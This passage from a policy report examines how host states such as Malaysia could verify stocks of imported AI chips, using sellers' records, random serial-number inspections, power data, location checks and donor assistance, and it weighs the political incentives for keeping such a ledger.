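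A host state's inspectors can catch lying importers and careless officials. But if the government itself is hiding the chips, outsiders need evidence that it does not control.

| Check | If an importer lied | If an official made a mistake | If the state is hiding chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' shipment records | Can reveal undeclared imports | Can reveal missing and duplicate entries | Useful, because the sellers are usually abroad |
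| Inspection of serial numbers | Can reveal that listed chips have gone | Can reveal wrong numbers and addresses | Useful only if outsiders choose the sample and see the machines |
| US end-use checks | Can test what a buyer declared | Little use, because each check follows one transaction | The state can refuse consent |
| Electricity use | Can reveal large discrepancies | Little use | Weak if the state supplies the figures |
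| Location reports from the chips | Can reveal chips that have left the country | Can reveal some wrong locations | Strong if the reports go directly abroad |

### What sellers' records can confirm

Comparing the ledger with sellers' records is the cheapest check because it requires no site inspections. Officials match the serial numbers of chips that manufacturers and exporters shipped against those that importers registered. A number found only in the sellers' records may belong to an undeclared import, while one found only in the ledger may be a typing error or belong to a chip that arrived through an unofficial dealer. However, sellers have to reveal commercially sensitive information about who their customers are and how much they buy.

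The licence applications and reports that the November 2026 rule requires should add to these records for Malaysia and Singapore. A host government that wanted to hide chips could not edit them.

Sellers' records show where the chips went first, not where they are now. Two records can also agree because the same person supplied the information for both. If a buyer tells the manufacturer and the customs service the same lie about who will use a server, their records will match.

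### How many chips to inspect

To find out whether chips are still in the country, someone has to look at them. Checking all 30,000 would take a long time and disturb every customer, so inspectors would draw a random sample from the ledger and ask to see those chips.

Suppose 2 per cent of the listed chips, or 600, are missing. Each chip the inspectors draw has a 98 per cent chance of being there. The probability that a sample of 150 includes at least one missing chip is:

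1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

Inspecting one chip in 200 therefore gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. That chance depends heavily on the share of chips missing but hardly at all on the length of the list, so inspecting 150 chips would work almost as well for a country with 300,000.

| Share missing | Missing chips out of 30,000 | Chance that a sample of 150 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
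|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 95% | about 150 |
| 1% | 300 | 78% | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 150 | 53% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 14% | about 3,000 |

The inspectors must draw the chips individually from the whole national list. Smugglers tend to take whole servers, so checking all 152 chips in 19 eight-chip servers, though easier, amounts to only 19 draws and lowers the chance of finding a gap to about 32 per cent. Visiting only a few sites is worse still. If all the missing chips belong at a single site out of 50, a team that visits three at random has a 6 per cent chance of picking the right one.

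A sample is better at detecting a problem than at measuring its size. If inspectors fail to find three of the 150 chips sampled, the best estimate is that 2 per cent of all the chips are missing. But the result is consistent with anything from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent, or roughly 120 to 1,700 chips. Some of the missing chips may be away for repair, so officials would still have to trace them.

Physical inspection needs more access than any other check, and Malaysia's plans do not seem to include it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls the lack of physical audits a weakness of the law the government proposed in November 2026.

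### Chips that were never on the list

A sample drawn from the ledger cannot include a chip that nobody registered. If a company secretly imported 2,000 chips, inspectors could find all 30,000 chips listed in the ledger and still not detect the other 2,000.

They can find some of these by working in the opposite direction. Instead of starting with an entry and looking for the chip, they choose positions in the data centres' racks at random and look up whatever they find there. If the buildings hold 32,000 chips and 2,000 are unlisted, each chip they pick has a 6.25 per cent chance of being unlisted. Fifty picks would find at least one with a probability of about 96 per cent:

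1 − 0.9375^50 ≈ 0.96

A company hiding chips would more likely keep them in a locked room, or in a building missing from the ledger, than scatter them among the listed ones. Inspectors therefore need the right to enter any room on a site. To find unlisted buildings, they need outside evidence, such as a delivery address from the seller or an unusually large electricity bill.

### Why counting boxes is not enough

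The arithmetic also holds only if inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people accused of diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and staging dummy servers for a manufacturer's audit and a Commerce Department inspection. The charges are unproven, and the department does not say whether the dummies fooled the auditors or the inspectors. BIS names the manufacturer as Supermicro and calls the case the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

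Inspecting a larger sample does not solve the problem of convincing dummies. If dummies replace half of the missing chips in the example, the chance that 150 inspections find a gap falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If they replace all of them, it falls to zero, because the inspectors record every item as present.

The inspectors therefore need evidence from the machine itself. They could ask the operator to switch on the chosen server, read the serial number from its electronics and compare it with the manufacturer's record. They could also have the server run a short calculation at a speed that only the listed model can reach. These checks require much more access than a walk through a warehouse, because the operator may have to interrupt a customer's work and let inspectors connect their own equipment.

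Surprise would help too. In the procedure that the Commerce Department OIG describes, BIS specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both before an end-use check. Notice is often necessary to get in, but it gives a dishonest company time to prepare. To check a ledger, inspectors could agree on the week of the visit in advance but wait until they arrive to say which serial numbers they will inspect.

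### How many checks can the United States make?

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. The year before, it made just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the text of an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

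Very few people do this work. According to the amendment, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking Congress to fund a total of 65, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). The figures of 11 and 25 may not cover exactly the same jobs, so the real increase could be smaller than it looks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million.

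Officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks. If there were 11 of them, each made about 147 in the year:

1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 11 ≈ 147

At that pace, visiting each of the 55 data centre projects operating in Malaysia once would take one officer a little over a third of a year. A programme limited to AI chips would therefore not need many inspectors. But reading serial numbers from running machines would take longer than an ordinary check, and the officer probably has several other countries to cover.

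The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined firearms exports in *Export Controls* (February 2025). It found that BIS had no dedicated staff for end-use checks in some high-risk regions and sometimes relied on the Commerce Department's trade promotion staff. Those staff might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. The same conflict of interest could arise with chips, which the US government also wants to sell.

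A June report with the same main title, GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant. In a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many people had left BIS.

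Some approved checks never happen. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS had approved 642 checks, but 23 never took place, and managers learned of this only from the auditors. The computer system could not alert anyone when a check was overdue. The 642 checks compare with about 9.3 million exports, but this comparison is unfair to BIS because most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction. BIS raised that objection when the auditors made a similar comparison for Russia.

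The Commerce Department OIG also found poor record-keeping in its Russia audit. It examined the files of 157 checks, and 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. For seven, the specialists could not find even the officer's trip report. A host state that accepted American inspections could reasonably ask for a copy of each result, to correct its own ledger and prove that the visit happened.

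The auditors also asked BIS to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that a fixed number would push officers to rush. That is a fair concern when officers inspect anything from firearms to machine tools. A chip ledger makes the number easier to set, because inspectors have a list to sample from and can calculate the sample size from the size of loss they want to detect.

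### What an electricity meter can reveal

AI servers use a lot of power, so a site's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many it is running. Malaysia's proposed law would require operators to disclose their power consumption as well as their chip imports, according to Tom's Hardware. The government also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use. That should discourage them from reserving far more than they need, which would make their reservations a better guide to their actual needs.

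The check needs little access, because the power company already reads the meter. But it is imprecise, because chips rarely draw exactly their rated power and the same meter may also serve cooling equipment and ordinary computers. An eight-chip Nvidia H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts when busy, so a site with 100 of these servers might draw up to 1,000 kilowatts. If the load normally varies between 60 and 90 per cent of the maximum, the meter will show 600 to 900 kilowatts.

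Now suppose the operator sells ten servers without reporting it. The normal range becomes 540 to 810 kilowatts, so a reading of 700 would be normal with or without those ten servers. If 60 servers were missing, the meter would show no more than 360 kilowatts, and an official should notice. If the operator had doubled its servers without registering the new ones, the meter would show at least 1,200 kilowatts.

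National power totals are even less precise. One per cent of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts of data centre capacity could power about 11,200 H200 chips, so a rounding error could hide the loss of that many chips. Power data are most useful for choosing which sites to inspect, including any large electricity user that has registered no chips.

### Location reports from the chips

A chip could also report its own location. The Chip Security Act would authorize the US commerce secretary to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, and in March 2026 the bill advanced to the full House of Representatives for a vote. Kozlowskyj expects chip companies to resist because of the cost and complexity.

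One way to check a location is to time a reply. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Southern China is well over 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there. It would be hard to tell Johor from Singapore this way, however, because they are so close that ordinary network delays would hide the difference.

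A slow answer proves very little, since the network may have been busy. No answer is also ambiguous, because the chip may be in China, in a storeroom or in a data centre with no outside connection. Chips already installed may not be able to produce the signature. Like the ledger, the method shows where a chip is but not who is using it.

Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but whoever received the reports would have a continuously updated map of the host state's computing power, possibly including chips used by its armed forces. Under the American bill, the reports would go to the Commerce Department, so the host state would need a separate agreement to see them.

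### Sharing data without giving away secrets

Most of these checks require someone to reveal information they would rather not share. Nvidia does not want competitors to see its customer list, nor do data centre operators want to disclose their clients, and governments may not want foreigners to know where their most important computers are. Much of this information can stay private, because a check usually needs only a small part of it.

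Two governments can compare serial numbers without exchanging their full lists. Each would use a formula to turn every serial number into a fixed code, known as a hash, and they would compare the codes. But serial numbers often follow a pattern, so someone could work them out from plain hashes by trying every possibility until the codes matched. To prevent this, an independent auditor could hold a secret key that forms part of the formula, and tell each government only which of its own entries had no match.

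A hash can also stop a state from altering its ledger before an inspection without being detected. The state would compute one code for the entire ledger and give it to the outsiders before anyone chose the sample. The outsiders could not learn the ledger's contents from the code, but changing any entry afterwards would produce a different code. Both sides would then contribute to the random draw, so neither could steer it. The state would reveal the owner and address of only the 150 chips drawn, plus enough information to prove that those entries were in the original ledger.

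Military and intelligence sites are harder to check. A state could let its own security-cleared officials inspect them and give outsiders only the serial numbers and test results, but then the outsiders would be relying on the government whose records they were trying to verify. It could also exclude those sites. If they held 3,000 of the 30,000 chips, the sample would leave out 10 per cent of the chips, five times the loss it was designed to detect. The outsiders should at least insist on a limit to the exemption and compare the declared number of exempt chips with sellers' records.

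Bureaucratic habits may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. GAO found that BIS did not give even the Defense, Energy and State Departments ready access to all the relevant information about licence applications, which was spread over several classified and unclassified systems. The State and Commerce Departments rely on a written agreement to share their watch lists of suspicious companies. They renewed it in February 2025, and it runs until 2029. GAO urged both departments to set up a process to keep it from lapsing. Singapore has already complained of receiving little American help over Supermicro, so a host state would be wise to get a written commitment on which records it will receive and how quickly.

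The public could see some of the results too. At BIS's request, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General blacked out sensitive details in its audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, but the published version still shows that 23 checks, on goods worth about $1.75 million, never took place. A host state could similarly publish how many chips the inspectors had drawn for inspection, how many they found and how many they could not find, without naming an owner or an address.

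## What help would a host state need, and why would it accept it?

No donor appears to have published a programme for helping a host state count its chips. But American, European and WCO programmes already provide many of the tools needed, and a government could combine them in about seven stages. The table's second column lists these existing tools. The choice of stages and the last two columns are inference.

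| Stage | Existing tool | What must change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment | Experts review a partner's laws and offices. | They would follow a server from arrival to scrapping, as well as a licence application. | Advisers who know how data centres work |
| 2. Legal power | Experts help to draft laws. | The law would cover imports and sales inside the country. | A model law on reporting stocks |
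| 3. Opening inventory | Licensing offices register traders. | Companies would declare what they hold. | Experience of a national count |
| 4. Pilot at a few sites | Donors run practical exercises and lend experts. | Training would move from ports to server rooms. | Tested forms and inspection routines |
| 5. Link to customs | Donors supply software and teach officers to recognise goods. | Import records would include serial numbers. | A way to match those records with the ledger |
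| 6. Data exchange with exporters | Officials hold workshops with industry and ask other governments about single cases. | Exporters' data would arrive regularly. | A commitment from the exporting state to share it |
| 7. Outside review | US officials make end-use checks. | Reviewers would draw random samples from the ledger. | A reviewer whom both governments accept |

The assessment would have to cover company ownership. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to companies whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A ledger that named only the local owner would be little help to a company applying for a US licence. According to Fulcrum, many Chinese technology firms own their subsidiaries through layers of companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and these structures change often. The investment screening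 courses that EXBS now offers would be more useful for this work than customs training.

Outreach advisers have experience drafting laws, and they could start from the Philippine rules on transfers between holders. Parliament should also specify who may see the records and for what purpose. A company has more reason to omit chips from its declaration if it expects the tax office, the police and a foreign government to read it.

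The opening inventory creates a legal risk for the companies that take part. BIS's May guidance lets genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice", but the legality of some past services to Chinese customers is still in dispute. An operator that declares 800 chips and names a Chinese user could be giving evidence to American investigators. Before the count began, the host would probably need a written understanding with Washington about how the US government may use the declarations.

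The pilot would test the reports that follow each sale, repair or move. It should include a colocation site, where one company owns the building and its tenants bring their own servers. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, from the Singapore research institute ISEAS, finds that such sites host a lot of Chinese computing. When they are counted, Chinese use of Malaysia's data centres may equal or exceed American use. The building's owner may know how much power a tenant draws but not which chips the tenant has installed, so tenants would have to report too. The pilot could begin with volunteers before parliament passes the law, since some operators would like good records to show BIS.

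The data exchange would require Washington to share information as well as request it. According to WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*, Malaysia's trade minister at the time said in 2025 that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In December 2026 his successor was asking Washington who the importers were. BIS could send host governments copies of the reports that exporters must now file, along with the names of licensed buyers. Malaysia could request this in a comment on the November rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

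The host would also have to pay for the ledger after the donor left. Anwar has said that foreign investors who need Malaysia's help to protect their supply chains should pay for it (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*, 2026). A registration fee would fit that policy. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in October were worth about $400,000 each. A yearly fee of $500 per server, about 0.125 per cent of that value, would raise $2 million from 4,000 servers, close to the $2.4 million in the State Department's 2026 call, which had to cover Malaysia and several other places.

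### What the host would gain

The main benefit would be easier access to chips. A Malaysian operator now needs a US licence for advanced chips, while American cloud companies are exempt. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) suggests that the exemption could give American firms an advantage in Thailand, and the same should be true in Malaysia. Local operators would therefore gain most from records that made BIS more willing to approve a licence.

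The United States does not appear to have promised easier licensing to countries that keep good records. A host should ask for that promise before it spends money on a ledger. Singapore is already discussing terms with the United States. In November the two countries agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to advanced American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

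Other American policies could make access less valuable. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga Research estimates that the restrictions could affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Kenanga does not expect the effects to become clearer until 2027.

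Malaysia also needs to reassure investors. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant quoted in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) says that capital "has become more selective" and thinks that funding could be hard to find for a project that relies mostly on Chinese clients or cannot show how it would meet the American requirements.

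Uncertainty alone can cost companies money. YTL Power, a Malaysian company with a data centre business, lost RM5.5 billion of its market value within days in November while investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed, according to Teoh. Investors would have found out sooner from an audited record of tenants and chips. Some operators would rather not have such a record, because it might also have confirmed investors' fears.

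The government could also use the data at home, though this is an inference, not an argument Malaysian ministers have made. Tax officials could check that a company claiming relief on new equipment had installed it. Security officials could find out which foreign companies control large clusters of chips. But each use gives companies another reason to hide chips, so the government may have to give up some of these uses to get an accurate count.

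### What the host would pay or lose

Listing the machines would take little work. If an employee needs ten minutes to record a server and its boards, a company with 1,000 servers would need about a month of one person's time:

1,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 167 hours

Identifying each tenant's ultimate owner, and rechecking whenever ownership changes, would cost much more. Companies already need clearer guidance and support to deal with the US licensing rules, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

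Losing Chinese business would be more serious. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. China supplied about RM38 billion of the investment Malaysia approved across all industries in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States supplied about RM60 billion. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed for in South East Asia "may not happen" because of the new US rules.

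Most of that loss would come from the American rules, whether or not Malaysia kept a ledger. A ledger would add to the loss if Chinese customers left to avoid official attention, or if BIS acted against them after Malaysia gave their names to Washington. The extra loss therefore depends largely on who can see the data.

The sovereignty objection is older than the November rule. Malaysia promised in a trade agreement with the United States to cooperate on export controls, sanctions and investment screening. It also agreed to match American import restrictions adopted for security reasons if Washington asked, according to JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries*. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, warned that such terms could erode Malaysia's freedom to set its own policy. Johari later said the agreement was no longer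 in force, after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind it in February 2026, according to WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*.

Anwar told parliament on 1 December 2026 that, if Washington insisted, he would accept a rule that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. But he would reject any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said he had told President Trump this when they met in Manila.

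Anwar was talking about investment and chip production, and he did not reject keeping records of imported chips. His government had also just advised data centres not to serve the seven blacklisted companies, so it is willing to act against particular firms. It would therefore probably accept a law that required every owner to report, whatever its nationality, but not one that barred Chinese tenants. The policy could still change. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anwar has asked two ministers to assess the effects of the American restrictions, which he called quite worrying but under control for now.

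### Policing, partnership or neutrality

*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that members of Congress who want stricter policing are trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill. There is a good case for pressure, because a host that earns money from Chinese customers has little reason to look closely at them. Malaysia began investigating Speedmatrix only after the affair had become an international scandal. Threats to foreign banks also seem to have reduced some of the trade in sensitive goods with Russia.

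But pressure can also make a government prefer not to know whether chips are missing. Suppose Malaysia counts its chips and finds 600 missing. It has done what Washington wanted, but BIS could use the count to accuse it of tolerating evasion. If it never counts, nobody can prove that any chips are missing. For a ledger to work, the United States would have to give better treatment to a host that reports and investigates a gap than to one that has no figures.

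Seer and Tseng argue for partnership in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, published by the US-based Pacific Forum. They are from DSET, a think tank funded by Taiwan's government. They call Malaysia a "compute neutral" because both the United States and China court it. They argue that policing from outside cannot close the loopholes, partly because Chinese companies can use chips without moving them. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers carried about 4.8 petabytes of training data into Malaysia on storage drives and trained models there on rented Nvidia-powered servers.

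Seer and Tseng propose a joint US-Malaysian framework under which data centres that use American technology would disclose their supply chains and end clients. The United States would keep a whitelist of trusted facilities and cross-check their declared chip use. The whitelist would give operators a clear reward for disclosure, which the November rule mostly lacks. Seer and Tseng do not explain how the cross-checks would work. Their stated aim is also to keep South East Asia out of China's economic orbit, so a government that wants to stay neutral may not want to join.

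Others argue that a host should not enforce another country's unilateral controls. Malaysians had no say in the American rules, and Washington can change them without consulting Malaysia. If Malaysia enforces them, it will also find it harder to refuse when China asks for help enforcing its own. An opinion article in the state-owned China Daily (2025) says that giving up control over AI chip regulation would amount to "surrendering national agency". Singapore takes a more moderate position. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but its customs service helps foreign investigators as far as Singapore's law permits, and the government said in 2025 that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' rules.

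None of these positions rules out a chip ledger. Even the China Daily article calls for a regional task force to harmonise export control standards and set up procedures for vetting end users. The positions differ on who may see the records. Supporters of policing would want BIS to see them all, while Seer and Tseng would give Washington oversight through an agreement. A neutral host would keep the data itself and answer requests under its own law.

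### Who should give the help

The table compares possible donors. It draws on what their programmes have done so far, but the judgments about chip records are inference.

| Donor | Expertise | Money | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | It knows its own licensing rules and can get sellers' records. | EXBS has had the largest budget, but the 2025 freeze showed that it can stop suddenly. | Washington would believe the results. Chinese companies would fear them. |
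| European Union | Serving officials can teach licensing, but they have no special access to Nvidia's sales records. | Budgets per country are small, and the current project in the region ends on 31 December 2026. | The EU is less involved in the dispute over chips, though China may still see it as close to Washington. |
| Regional body (ASEAN) | Singapore has a lot. Laos passed its first law on dual-use trade only in 2023. | It has no known fund for this work. | Members may find it easier to accept, but they compete for data centres. |
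| International body, such as the WCO | The WCO can train customs officers worldwide, but it does not count goods after they clear customs. | Its training depends on donors, including EXBS. | It has members on both sides, which could also make agreement slow. |

American help has a drawback. An EXBS adviser has to find the weaknesses in a partner's system to fix them, but works for the same government as the BIS officials who can punish the partner for them. Malaysian officials might therefore hide problems from the people best able to help. European or WCO advisers would have less of this problem, since their employers don't decide who gets Nvidia's chips.

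Fulcrum recommends that South East Asian governments coordinate their export controls so that outside powers cannot play them off against each other. If Malaysia alone required reports, some operators might move to Thailand or Indonesia. A common reporting rule would remove that incentive, but all ASEAN members would have to agree on it, and many are still writing their basic laws.

Dividing the work may be the most practical approach. European or Singaporean officials could help draft the law, the WCO could train customs officers, and the United States could supply sales records without running the ledger. An auditor acceptable to both Malaysia and the United States could do the outside review. This would be harder to coordinate than one large American project, but the region's export control donors already meet twice a year.

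### Would the same records serve an agreement among rivals?

If the United States and China agreed to limit the largest AI training runs, each would want to know how much computing power the other was using in third countries. They might turn to the ledgers that host states already kept, but a ledger built for American export controls would be poorly suited to this.

A chip ledger modelled on export controls might leave out some of the chips that matter. Malaysia's 2025 permit applies only to high-performance chips of US origin. If a host had 30,000 American chips and 10,000 Chinese ones, a ledger with the same scope would miss a quarter of the total. Export controls give the United States no reason to count Chinese-made chips in Malaysia, but a limit on AI training would have to include them. According to Seer and Tseng, Malaysia has considered using Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI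 project, although it distanced itself from the plan in 2025.

A ledger built around the American rules would record Chinese customers in detail but might contain little about American ones, because the rules mainly concern whether a chip's user has a Chinese parent company. China could not use it to check whether an American company was keeping to the limit.

The American rules also change quickly. BIS issued a worldwide licensing framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. Earlier that year, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences covering certain chips bound for China. A host that designed its forms around one of these policies might have had to redesign them within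 months.

China would have little reason to trust records that went to Washington first. It might suspect that the host had changed them under American pressure, or fear that BIS would use them to choose the next companies to blacklist.

A host could keep the option open by recording every chip above a performance threshold, whoever made it, and asking all owners and large users the same questions. It could store the data under its own law and release it to other governments on equal terms. The serial numbers, trained inspectors and initial inventory would be useful for either purpose. But the United States might be less willing to pay for these records, since Chinese officials could eventually have the same access to them as American officials.
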